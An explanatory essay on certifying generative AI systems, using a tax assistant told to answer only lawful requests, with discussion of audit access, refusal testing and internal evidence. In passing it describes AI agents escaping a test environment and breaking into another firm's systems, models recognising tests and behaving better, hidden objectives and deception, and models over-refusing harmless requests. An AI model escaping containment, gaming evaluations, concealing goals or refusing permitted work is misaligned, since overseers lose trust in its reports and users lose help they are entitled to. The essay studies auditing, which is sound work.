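# Can Anyone Certify That a Generative AI System Met a Stated Condition?

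## What it means to certify that an AI system met a condition

A certificate is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that something meets a requirement. Radio transmitters need one before they go on sale in the United States. Regulators and buyers increasingly want certificates for generative AI systems, the programs that write text, code or images in reply to a request. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of a move towards compulsory audits. Because nobody can yet fully interpret the internal workings of these systems, a certifier must rely on tests, records and outside checks.

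Suppose a company builds a tax-help assistant on a large language model and instructs it to answer only lawful requests. The assistant should answer a taxpayer who asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, and refuse one who asks for invoices for work that never took place. The tax authority, or an accountancy firm that wants to offer the assistant to its clients, would like somebody to certify that the assistant follows this instruction. What would that person be certifying?

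### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Engineers and standards bodies have settled terms for this work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the two main international standards organisations, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils its specified requirements. The object may be a product, service, person, organisation or claim. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation.

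*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes the steps that lead to an attestation. An assessor gathers evidence about the object by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object fulfils the requirement and, if it does, issues a statement saying so, which is the attestation. Repeated checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid afterwards. A test alone is not an attestation, because it produces only a report, and a person or body still has to decide what the report shows and sign for that decision.

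ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for attestation by a third party, which is independent of the object's provider and has no user's interest in the object. They call attestation by the first party, the provider, a declaration, and they have no name for attestation by a second party, which has a user's interest in the object. The tax company's own statement about its assistant would be a declaration, even if the company hired an outside consultant and controlled the work. The tax authority's finding would not count as certification either, since ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers and the public among the second parties. In the looser, everyday sense, a certificate of compliance is a statement by a named party that a specified system met a specified condition, within a stated scope and period. Whoever issues it, the statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal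 guarantee.

A certificate may also concern the product or the organisation behind it. Product certification would cover the tax assistant. Management-system certification would cover how the company operates, including who approves releases, how it handles complaints and which records it keeps. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, from the German national accreditation body, argue that assessors have to approach complex neural networks indirectly, largely through the management system, because scientists have not yet agreed on how to measure properties such as robustness. They call management-system certificates the only "trust anchor" available for such models. This approach relies heavily on documented procedures, but a company can review every release and log every incident and still ship an assistant that writes fake invoices. Good procedures make the company more likely to notice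 the problem, but certifying them doesn't show how often the assistant fails.

To certify a product, someone has to define what the product includes. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify an existing emotion-recognition program and found that the catalogue they followed required a well-defined object, with the AI component as part of a larger system. The tax assistant includes its language model, the company's written instructions, any tax documents that the software looks up, any filters on inputs and outputs, and the settings under which the model runs.

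### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The assistant's software joins the company's instructions and the user's question into one long sequence of them. The model is a fixed arithmetic function with billions of learned numbers, called weights. It takes the sequence and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

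*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It goes on until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

Suppose a user asks for the fake invoices, and only two first tokens are in play: one that opens a refusal, with a score of 2, and one that opens a helpful reply, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 the refusal comes up about 88 times in a hundred and the helpful opening 12 times. Lower the temperature to 0.5 and the helpful opening drops to about 2 in a hundred; raise it to 2 and it climbs to 27. The weights are the same in all three cases. (The figures are invented, and a real reply can still change course after its first word.)

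The same prompt gives different answers because the software chooses tokens partly at random. Replies often differ even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score. Computers round their sums, and the order of the additions can depend on what else the server is processing at that moment, so a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers also sometimes change the replies by swapping in a weaker or more compressed model, without telling anyone, when their servers are overloaded.

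### Opacity, and who gets to see what

People call language models opaque. The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Durán and Formanek (2018) quote and then criticize in *Grounds for trust*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity in this sense is relative to the person, so the same model can be more opaque to a taxpayer than to the engineer who trained it.

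Durán and Formanek add that a person can fall short in two ways, by lacking access to the steps or by having access but being unable to survey them, which means checking them all with the time and mental capacity available. The taxpayer lacks access, while the engineer has it but can't survey the steps. She could print out the trillions of multiplications behind a refusal and be no nearer to knowing whether the assistant had refused because the request was unlawful. This distinction resolves an apparent disagreement in the literature. Autischer and colleagues cite a white paper in which TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz insist that machine-learning systems are white boxes, since an analyst can examine every operation. That is right about access, at least for an analyst who has the files.

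Researchers disagree about how much opacity matters for certification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe the tradition of safety-critical engineering, in which those who build and assess a system must understand it almost completely. A neural network fails that standard because its implementation is hard to analyze and tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, ask for less. They define auditability as a system's capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable, and they rely on documentation, traceable data and access to logs to make this possible. The disagreement is partly about what the certifier wants to claim, and it becomes easier to resolve once the possible claims are separated.

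An assessor's access to an AI system comes in recognised grades. With black-box access, the assessor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities. White-box access also includes the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents.

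Authors draw the boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sometimes count a model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it replies) as part of black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the prompts and logs of a deployed system without any view of the model's internals. Certifiers would do better to list what they saw than to name a category of access.

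Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, tabulate who typically gets what:

- The developer's own teams have white-box access.
- Trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access.
- Regulators have grey-box or white-box access.
- Outside researchers, civil society and users have black-box access.

The entry for regulators looks optimistic. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, because deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Both descriptions may be fair, since the entry covers planned oversight and the paper covers investigations after an incident.

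Third-party auditors have also often had less to work with than the list suggests. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of the leading companies' models mostly worked through black-box interfaces and rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organization is sending six people to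 OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they may see.

Outside access was limited, however, after a breach earlier in 2026, when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. A certifier of a tax assistant would have no famous incident to give her leverage, so she should probably expect no more than black-box access.

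### Six claims in one sentence

Brundage and colleagues complain that AI companies seldom make claims specific enough to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. "The assistant answers only lawful requests" would be a poor claim to start with, because a certifier who signs it might mean any of six things.

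| Claim | In the case of the tax assistant | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | This reply to this user met the condition | The recorded request and reply, with a ruling that they meet the condition | The same record, with the opposite ruling |
| Failure rate | The assistant answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unlawful requests that users send | At a stated level of confidence, a random sample of such requests whose upper confidence bound lies below 1 in 1,000 | A random sample with so many failures that a true rate below 1 in 1,000 is no longer credible |
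| Every permitted input | No permitted input makes the assistant answer an unlawful request | A mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check, that covers every permitted input and every reply it could produce | One witness |
| Mechanism | The model evaluated whether the request was lawful and acted on the result | Disputed; the best candidate is an internal signal that tracks lawfulness, together with an experiment in which changing the signal changes the reply | Evidence that replies depend on something else, such as alarming words, while lawfulness stays the same |
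| Training data | The developer did not train the model on customers' tax returns | A complete training record, with evidence that ties it to these weights | Text from the returns that the model reproduces and could have got from nowhere else |
| Identity | The assistant in use today is the one that the certifier tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the model, instructions and settings, taken from the tested system and from the running service | A mismatch, or differences between the two systems' replies that chance cannot explain |

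An upper confidence bound is a figure, calculated from a sample, that exceeds the true failure rate with a stated confidence such as 95%. A witness is a recorded input and output that break the condition, which anyone can check by rerunning the input. The training-data claim can also be positive, for instance that the developer did train the model on the current tax code. In that case, the material's absence from the complete record refutes the claim.

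The same evidence can affect the claims in different rows differently. If the assistant produces a single fake invoice in reply to a permitted input, that disproves the claim about every permitted input but not a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A thousand refusals without a failure support the claimed rate but provide very little evidence for the claim about every permitted input.

The mechanism claim and the claim that the reply met the condition do not imply each other. An assistant might refuse the fake invoices because the word "fake" appeared in the request. Its reply would meet the condition although nothing in the system had evaluated lawfulness. Or the model might evaluate lawfulness, get the law wrong and act on the wrong result. The mechanism claim would then be true, but the reply would break the condition. Whether a certificate needs the mechanism claim is disputed. Agustin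 V. Startari has argued in print that without it, such certificates have no epistemic basis.

Carnahan and Phelps describe a similar contrast in older standards, using the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and leaves the manufacturer free to choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. "Answer only lawful requests" could be a requirement on the assistant's output or on how the assistant arrives at it, and the company's instruction leaves unclear which. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, to avoid blocking innovation. That reason applies here too, though a regulator may have other reasons for wanting to know how the assistant reached its decision.

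ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A certifier can verify whether last Tuesday's reply met the condition, but for a claim about the failure rate in the coming tax season, the certifier can confirm at most that it is plausible. The identity claim connects past tests with present use. Without it, a certificate may accurately describe a system that is no longer in use.

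The access that a certifier needs varies with the claim, and Goyal and colleagues have put some numbers behind this. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the audited model each could see, how many queries it could send and how large it was. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. There, more queries and a larger auditor did more good than deeper access. In another the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access was decisive. When the task was to spot lies told by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could see made most of the difference, and on unfamiliar kinds of lie deeper access did not always help. (A hidden layer is one stage of the model's internal computation.)

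The first two experiments used small artificial classifiers, so their results apply only loosely to a tax assistant. Still, a failure rate is an average over many cases, like the fairness gap, and a certifier with black-box access and a large query budget can estimate it fairly well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

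### What has to be settled before anyone can check

The company's instruction is too vague for anyone to check any of these claims about the assistant's replies. The company didn't specify which country's law determines what is lawful, or as of what date. A student who asks how VAT fraud works is doing nothing illegal, but a fraudster might find the answer useful. It is also unclear whether the assistant has answered if it declines to help but explains in passing how the scheme works.

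The judge is the rule, person or classifier that decides whether an output breaks the condition. Two judges can disagree about the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, across the groups, so the two sides disagreed about which standard to apply.

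Software judges can make obvious mistakes. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a common automatic judge for detecting successful attacks on a model's safeguards. They gave it replies to harmless requests, where no attack existed, and it flagged 61 to 70% of them as successful attacks. A failure rate based on such a judge mostly reflects the judge's errors. The certifier therefore has to name the judge and find out how often it errs, preferably by comparing its verdicts with human rulings on a sample of the same replies.

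The set of permitted inputs needs the same treatment. It must be clear whether the certificate covers questions in Spanish, scanned receipts, or fifty-turn conversations. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough for confidence in its electrical safety. A certificate for short typed questions in English has the same shortcoming if customers upload documents. The set is also enormous, whatever its limits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens, and although most are gibberish, there are too many sensible ones to test them all.

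A certificate must also identify the exact version of the model, since a brand name is too vague. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidated the results already collected. The certifier also needs the exact text of the company's instructions, because changing one sentence in them can alter the replies, just as new weights can.

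Sampling settings belong on the certificate because they change how often a system answers a request. In the earlier example, the imaginary assistant opened a helpful reply to the fake-invoice request 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 2% of the time at 0.5. Whether it answers the request is therefore a matter of probability, and that probability depends on the temperature. The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has a 1.8% chance of success and the draws are independent, a tester who sends each request once will report the 1.8%, but a user who asks 20 times has about a 30% chance of getting at least one helpful opening.

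### Why the test must include lawful requests

The condition "answer *only* lawful requests" has a logical gap because it forbids answering unlawful requests but does not require answering lawful ones. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message satisfies it. The single-answer claim, the failure-rate claim and the claim about every permitted input would all be true of such a program, and the last would even be easy to prove.

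Zhang and colleagues sent four small open models harmful requests and harmless requests on the same themes. When the requests were in an unusual text format, one model refused nearly all of both kinds. Another refused about nine in ten of the harmful requests and three in ten of the harmless ones. A tester who sent only harmful requests would have ranked the first model slightly higher, even though its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The same model had distinguished the two kinds quite well in ordinary text, which is another reason to specify the form of the permitted inputs as well as their subject.

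Zhang and colleagues measure the difference with the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does a model that refuses nothing. They also followed one model through successive stages of further training and saw the gap widen by 0.26 on the requests in the unusual format, while refusals of the harmful requests showed no clear change. Testing only harmful requests would have missed the improvement. All four models were small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for larger ones, but the harm gap can be calculated the same way for a model of any size.

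For the tax assistant, the company and the certifier should amend the condition to require that it refuse unlawful requests and answer lawful ones. Questions about filing deadlines would be too easy as the lawful requests, because an assistant that refuses anything mentioning an invoice could still pass. It would be better to pair the request for invoices for work that never took place with a request for help invoicing work that the user finished last year and forgot to bill. An assistant that refuses both requests in every such pair scores 100% on the unlawful half of the test and zero on the lawful half, and the certificate should give both scores.

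## Whether a certificate must show what happened inside the system

Suppose the tax assistant does well on such pairs. A certifier could report both scores without knowing whether the model had evaluated the lawfulness of even one request. Agustin V. Startari holds that a certificate issued without that knowledge has no epistemic basis. If he is right, the certifier has little reason to continue, because nearly all the evidence she can get leaves that question open.

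### Startari's theorem

In *TLOC*, Startari (2025) calls the result the Theorem of the Limit of Conditional Obedience Verification. The opening example is much like the tax assistant. Someone tells a model to respond only to valid legal requests, and its replies look right. Startari asks whether anyone can verify that the model followed the rule "not merely by outcome, but by internal execution".

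The notation is brief. The prompt is x and the reply is y. C(x) is the condition, a function that returns 1 or 0, for instance 1 for a lawful request and 0 for an unlawful one. The activation path π(x) is the whole series of the model's activations on the way from x to y. The sign ⊢ stands for logical entailment, so that A ⊢ B means that B follows from A, and y ⊨ C means that the reply appears to comply with the condition. A model shows conditional obedience if

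C(x) = 1 ⇒ π(x) ⊢ Exec(y) ∧ y ⊨ C

In words, whenever the condition holds, the activation path entails the execution of the reply (Startari does not define "Exec"), and the reply complies. To verify this, an observer needs proof that the model evaluated C(x) before it produced y, which Startari writes as π(x) ⊢ C(x). The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model chooses its reply by statistical estimation, from the probabilities P(y | x).
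2. Its activation path consists of continuous numbers, with no logical steps that an outsider could read.
3. Therefore no function inside the path computes C(x).
4. Therefore nobody can show that π(x) ⊢ C(x).
5. Therefore nobody can verify that the reply obeyed the condition, however compliant it looks.

Startari concludes that no regulator, auditor or user can certify that a generative system obeyed a condition, and that any certification of compliance is "external, approximate, and non-epistemic". External certification relies on outputs, tests, records and outside controls, and makes no claim about how the model reached its output. Epistemic certification, in Startari's sense, would require evidence that the system itself evaluated the condition and acted on the result. The theorem does not apply to programs written in explicit logical rules, such as those in the language Prolog, and Startari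 proposes adding a module of such rules to language models.

### Where the proof fails

In the definition, C is a property of the prompt, but in "y ⊨ C" it is a standard for the reply. If C(x) = 1 means that the request is lawful, the definition requires nothing when the request is unlawful, so a model that wrote every fake invoice anyone asked for could still satisfy it. Adding a clause that requires refusal when C(x) = 0 would fix this.

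The entailment sign is harder to repair, because entailment holds between propositions and a list of activations such as (0.31, −1.20, 4.07) is not a proposition. Nothing follows from the list until someone supplies a rule for reading it, such as "the model treats the request as lawful if the third number exceeds 2". Startari offers no such rule and no way to tell whether one is good. The exemption for Prolog needs more justification, because a Prolog program runs on a chip whose states are voltages, and voltages don't entail anything either. We can say that the program evaluates a rule because engineers can reliably translate the voltages into symbols. Whether a comparable translation exists for the tax assistant's model is a question of fact that a definition can't settle.

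A workable substitute for π(x) ⊢ C(x) would need a readout function h such that h(π(x)) matches C(x) across a stated range of requests, and the reply would have to depend on what h reads. Researchers look for such a readout with probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) and test whether the reply depends on it by altering the activations.

The whole proof depends on step 3. Startari supports this step by arguing that these models are trained by optimisation over statistical gradients, which prevents any internal function from computing C. But the annex that sets out the proof formally lists the absence of such a function as an assumption, so the proof assumes what it most needs to show.

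As a general statement about neural networks, step 3 is also false. Take a tax form with two boxes, "resident" and "non-resident", and the condition that the taxpayer ticked exactly one of them. Let a and b be 1 for a tick and 0 for a blank, and let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

relu(a + b) − 2 · relu(a + b − 1)

equals 1 for one tick and 0 for none or two. This is a neural network with two hidden units. Its weights are ordinary real numbers of the kind that gradient training adjusts, and it computes a yes-or-no condition exactly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains thousands of such units (or smoothed versions of them) in every layer.

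The tick-box network shows that continuous weights and statistical training don't rule out a model computing lawfulness, though it doesn't show that any model does, and lawfulness is far harder to compute. "Predict the next word" describes what the engineers rewarded, not which calculations the network came to perform to earn the reward. Startari also requires the internal function to agree with C on the inputs in question, but if that meant perfect agreement on every request, human tax inspectors would fail too.

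Startari alternates between two premises, that the model has no function for evaluating lawfulness and that outsiders cannot see one. If the model had no such function, the certifier would know that it never evaluates lawfulness, and the mechanism claim would be verifiably false. If the function may exist but outsiders cannot see it, the theorem describes the limits of current access and tools, which can change.

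Startari's own proposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that activations are unreadable in principle. One is to log part of the activation path. Startari writes that when a model wrongly refuses a lawful request, the log could confirm that no evaluation took place. If a log can show that an evaluation is missing, then activations do carry information about evaluations. Startari also writes that a generative model would falsify the theorem if it represented C as a symbolic object, provably evaluated it and acted on the result. This definition excludes the most natural counterexample, a network that tracks lawfulness flawlessly in continuous numbers.

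The last step of the argument goes from "nobody has shown that the system evaluated the condition" to "nobody has shown that the system kept to it". But a vending machine that stocks only soft drinks never sells alcohol to a child, even though it cannot check anyone's age, and an inspector could certify this by looking at the shelves. Startari would call this "apparent obedience" and reserve accountability for obedience in which the system evaluates the condition. That seems wrong for a rule about who ends up with alcohol.

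### Two systems that no output can tell apart

Part of Startari's claim holds, and the proof is short. Let X be the set of permitted inputs, where an input is the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length. X is finite because the vocabulary is finite and the length is limited. System A evaluates whether each request is lawful, by any method, and answers or refuses accordingly. System B is a lookup table that stores A's reply to every x in X and prints that reply when a user sends x. By construction, A(x) = B(x) for every permitted input.

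Suppose a certifier has black-box access to one of the two systems. She sends an input, reads the reply, uses it to choose the next input, and continues until she reaches a verdict. Her first input is the same whichever system she has, so the first reply is the same. Her second input and its reply are then the same too, and so on to the end. The two transcripts therefore match, and so do the verdicts. If she decides that the system evaluates the condition, she is wrong about B, and if she decides that it does not, she is wrong about A. This is true even if she sends every input in X.

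Language models choose their words partly at random, so B's table has to hold the probability of each possible reply instead of a single reply. The transcripts from A and B then have the same probability distribution. If her procedure returns "evaluates" with probability p for A, it also does so with probability p for B. Her chance of error is 1 − p on A and p on B, which add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin.

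The philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table in 1981 to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a more practical version of this argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They point out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

Nobody could build B, since the 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs alone would need roughly as many rows as the Earth has atoms. A certifier who knows that the assistant fits on one server can rule the table out, but she is then relying on a fact about the hardware that she didn't learn from the outputs. Smaller programs that imitate A could also fit on a server. A filter that reacts to alarming words, for example, only has to agree with A on the inputs she happens to try. Paired requests expose the crude filters, because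 both requests in a pair mention invoices, and every new pair eliminates a few more shortcuts. Output tests are therefore worth running because they can refute particular accounts of how the assistant works, but they can't establish the account that the certificate would state.

The proof does not apply to white-box methods, since A and B are quite different inside. It also doesn't undermine claims about replies, because A and B have the same failure rate, a witness against one is a witness against the other, and either both satisfy the claim about every permitted input or neither does. A certifier who signs one of those claims therefore doesn't need to know which of the two systems she has.

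The difference matters outside X. Suppose Parliament changes the tax code and the company adds the new text to the documents that the assistant reads. System A may be able to apply the new text, but System B has no row for it. Probably the best reason for a regulator to care about mechanism is that it affects how the system will behave where nobody has tested it.

### What a 95% refusal rate leaves open

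Startari's strongest argument concerns single cases. He writes that a system may refuse 95% of illegal prompts and people will credit it with understanding legality, but the figure cannot be used to confirm what happened in any one instance. He is right, and the point does not depend on the theorem. If the assistant refused 95 of 100 unlawful requests, the model may have evaluated all 100 and misjudged five, or evaluated none and reacted to words that happened to occur in 95. Anywhere from 0 to 95 of the refusals could therefore have come from an evaluation. A larger sample would give a better estimate of the refusal rate but would not narrow that range.

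The rate is also an uncertain guide to the next reply. The assistant might refuse 95% of all unlawful requests, 99% of those about invoices and 70% of those in Spanish. If someone then sends an unlawful request about invoices in Spanish, it is unclear which figure applies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. A refusal rate is therefore more useful to the tax authority, which cares about thousands of replies, than to a taxpayer who cares about the one she receives.

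A better option is to have a judge read the request and the reply and rule directly on whether the reply met the condition. This doesn't require a rate, which is only a way to guess about replies that no one has examined.

### Computational reliabilism

In using the word "non-epistemic", Startari assumes that evidence counts towards knowledge only if it shows an inner evaluation. Many philosophers would reject this. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. You are justified in believing that there is a cup on the table because your eyesight is good, even if you have never studied the retina.

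Juan M. Durán has extended this view to algorithms. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) contrasts two accounts of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On the internalist account, someone must show the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the person must have reasons to believe that this was the path. On Durán's own account, computational reliabilism, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. Reliability here is a propensity to give true outputs most of the time, so it covers what the algorithm would do in suitable cases as well as what it has done so far. The account is externalist because the grounds for belief lie outside the algorithm's workings.

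Those grounds are what Durán calls reliability indicators, and they come in three types:

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, validation against independent data and the care with which developers collected the data. The scores on paired requests belong here.
- **Scientific practice** concerns whether the developers built the field's concepts and expert knowledge into the algorithm. For the assistant, one would ask whether tax lawyers defined "unlawful" and whether the software consults the current tax code.
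- **Social construction** covers debate, replication and acceptance by the people competent to judge, such as accountants who contest particular refusals.

Durán thinks a good score is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the first result. Durán still judges the network unreliable, because nothing connects its categories to any evidence or theory about crime. A reliabilist who shares this view would not certify the tax assistant on a 95% refusal rate alone.

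A definition of justification does not settle which algorithms are reliable. If the assistant is in fact reliable, a taxpayer may be justified in believing its answers without knowing why. But a certifier signs a statement for other people to rely on, so she has to show that the assistant is reliable in the cases the certificate covers. Durán accepts that reliability can be local. By his account, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local clinicians. He also leaves open how to weigh the indicators against each other, so a certifier has no rule for combining, for example, excellent test scores with criticism from a panel of tax lawyers.

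Paul Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, has raised the related objection that some errors are too serious to ignore even though they are too rare to change the statistics. If an assistant handled 100,000 requests properly and then guided one user through a large fraud, Humphreys would stop calling it reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that one should first rerun the algorithm under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. If not, it may have been bad luck, and the earlier verdict can stand. When the error is systematic, one should next find out which indicator was inadequate, wrong or missing. If the trouble comes from a changed context, one should also suspend trust in that context until someone fixes the problem.

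Durán's example of misplaced trust is the rocket Ariane 5. Its engineers reused a guidance module that had worked on Ariane 4, but that record was little evidence that the module would work on the new rocket. About 37 seconds into the flight, Ariane 5 broke up because the module tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer and the number was too large.

The advice to run the algorithm again needs changing for language models, because a single rerun can fail to reveal a stable feature of the system. If the assistant has a 2% chance of writing a fake invoice in reply to a certain request, there is a 98% chance that one rerun won't produce one. The certifier would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

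*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) builds on Durán's view and calls for an institutionalised division of epistemic labour. Certification is such a division, because the taxpayer relies on the certifier, who relies on testers and lawyers.

With Durán's work, we can be more exact about Startari's three adjectives. "External" is accurate as long as nobody looks inside the model. "Approximate" fits a failure rate but not a witness, which refutes the claim about every permitted input outright. "Non-epistemic" is accurate only if we reserve "epistemic" for evidence of an inner evaluation, which reliabilists have good reason not to do. Test results can justify beliefs about the assistant's replies, but not the belief that it evaluated lawfulness. Computational reliabilism can't justify that belief either, because systems A and B produce equally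 good replies.

### Two position papers on what regulators should ask for

In May 2026, two groups of researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about AI regulation. Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, object that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that behavioural testing cannot provide, especially evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when independent parties cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence does not support the claim.

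To find out how common the problem is, they examined 21 governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, a transparency law for advanced models. They compared the access that each instrument's accepted evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators could routinely get, and they call the difference the audit gap. All seven instruments that they discuss most closely had a gap, and SB-53 had the largest. They admit that the coding involves a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. They also based evaluators' access on agreements from 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their offices.

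Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model stays within limits on bias, is robust or has some capability, but not that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They propose a pilot in which a company supports a claim with refusal statistics and three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat each of these in a sealed computing environment, check the results against minimum scores fixed beforehand, and publish the outcome, pass or fail.

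They concede that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is not mature enough to close the gap by itself. The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence may prove as fragile as behavioural evidence. They would therefore require all three kinds of evidence to agree, which helps only to the extent that they don't share a weakness.

The pilot would also do little to address their central worry about hidden objectives. It admits only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of held-out test cases, such as "the model refuses detailed help with making bioweapons", and "the model has no hidden objective" is not such a claim. The pilot would suit the tax assistant fairly well, because a verifier can put unlawful requests into a test set, and the internal evidence would bear on whether the refusals depend on lawfulness.

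In *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), Konrad, Adam and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern Denmark, argue against making internal evidence the deciding condition for deploying an AI system. They hold that transparency is unnecessary where others can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody limits the system's use, monitors it or is accountable for it. Their main analogy is to surgeons, whom medical authorities license on the basis of examinations, supervised practice and outcomes, without a theory of how surgeons think. The authorities can also revoke the licence.

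For the second half of the argument, they cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between a model's internal detection of hazards and its behaviour. Similarly, a tax assistant's activations might register that a request was fraudulent while the assistant still supplied the invoices, so certifying the internal signal would not certify the assistant's behaviour.

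Konrad and colleagues require six properties instead of transparency: authorisation for a specific domain, outputs that outsiders can check, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Each property scores 1 or 0, and a single 0 blocks authorisation. Existing regimes would often fail this test. A review they cite found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release.

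The surgeon analogy shows that societies license experts whose minds they can't inspect, but it gives less support to doing the same for a system whose behaviour is unfamiliar. Examiners know a great deal about people, including how far skill in one operation carries over to the next and how candidates cheat. Konrad and colleagues themselves stress that a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one, and that models can often recognise a test. Seth and Sankarapu make the corresponding point about aviation, where testing works partly because physics limits the ways an aircraft can fail.

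The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, and they name deceptive objectives as the plausible case. But none of the six properties they score covers whether anyone looked for such objectives, so a system could score 1 on all six without anyone examining its internals.

### Which of the six claims need evidence from inside

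Konrad and colleagues are right about single answers, since a ruling on the recorded reply is enough. They are also right about failure rates, and Seth and Sankarapu would mostly agree, since they accept behavioural evidence for bounded claims of this kind. The exception is a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, because its measured rate would understate how often it fails during the tax season.

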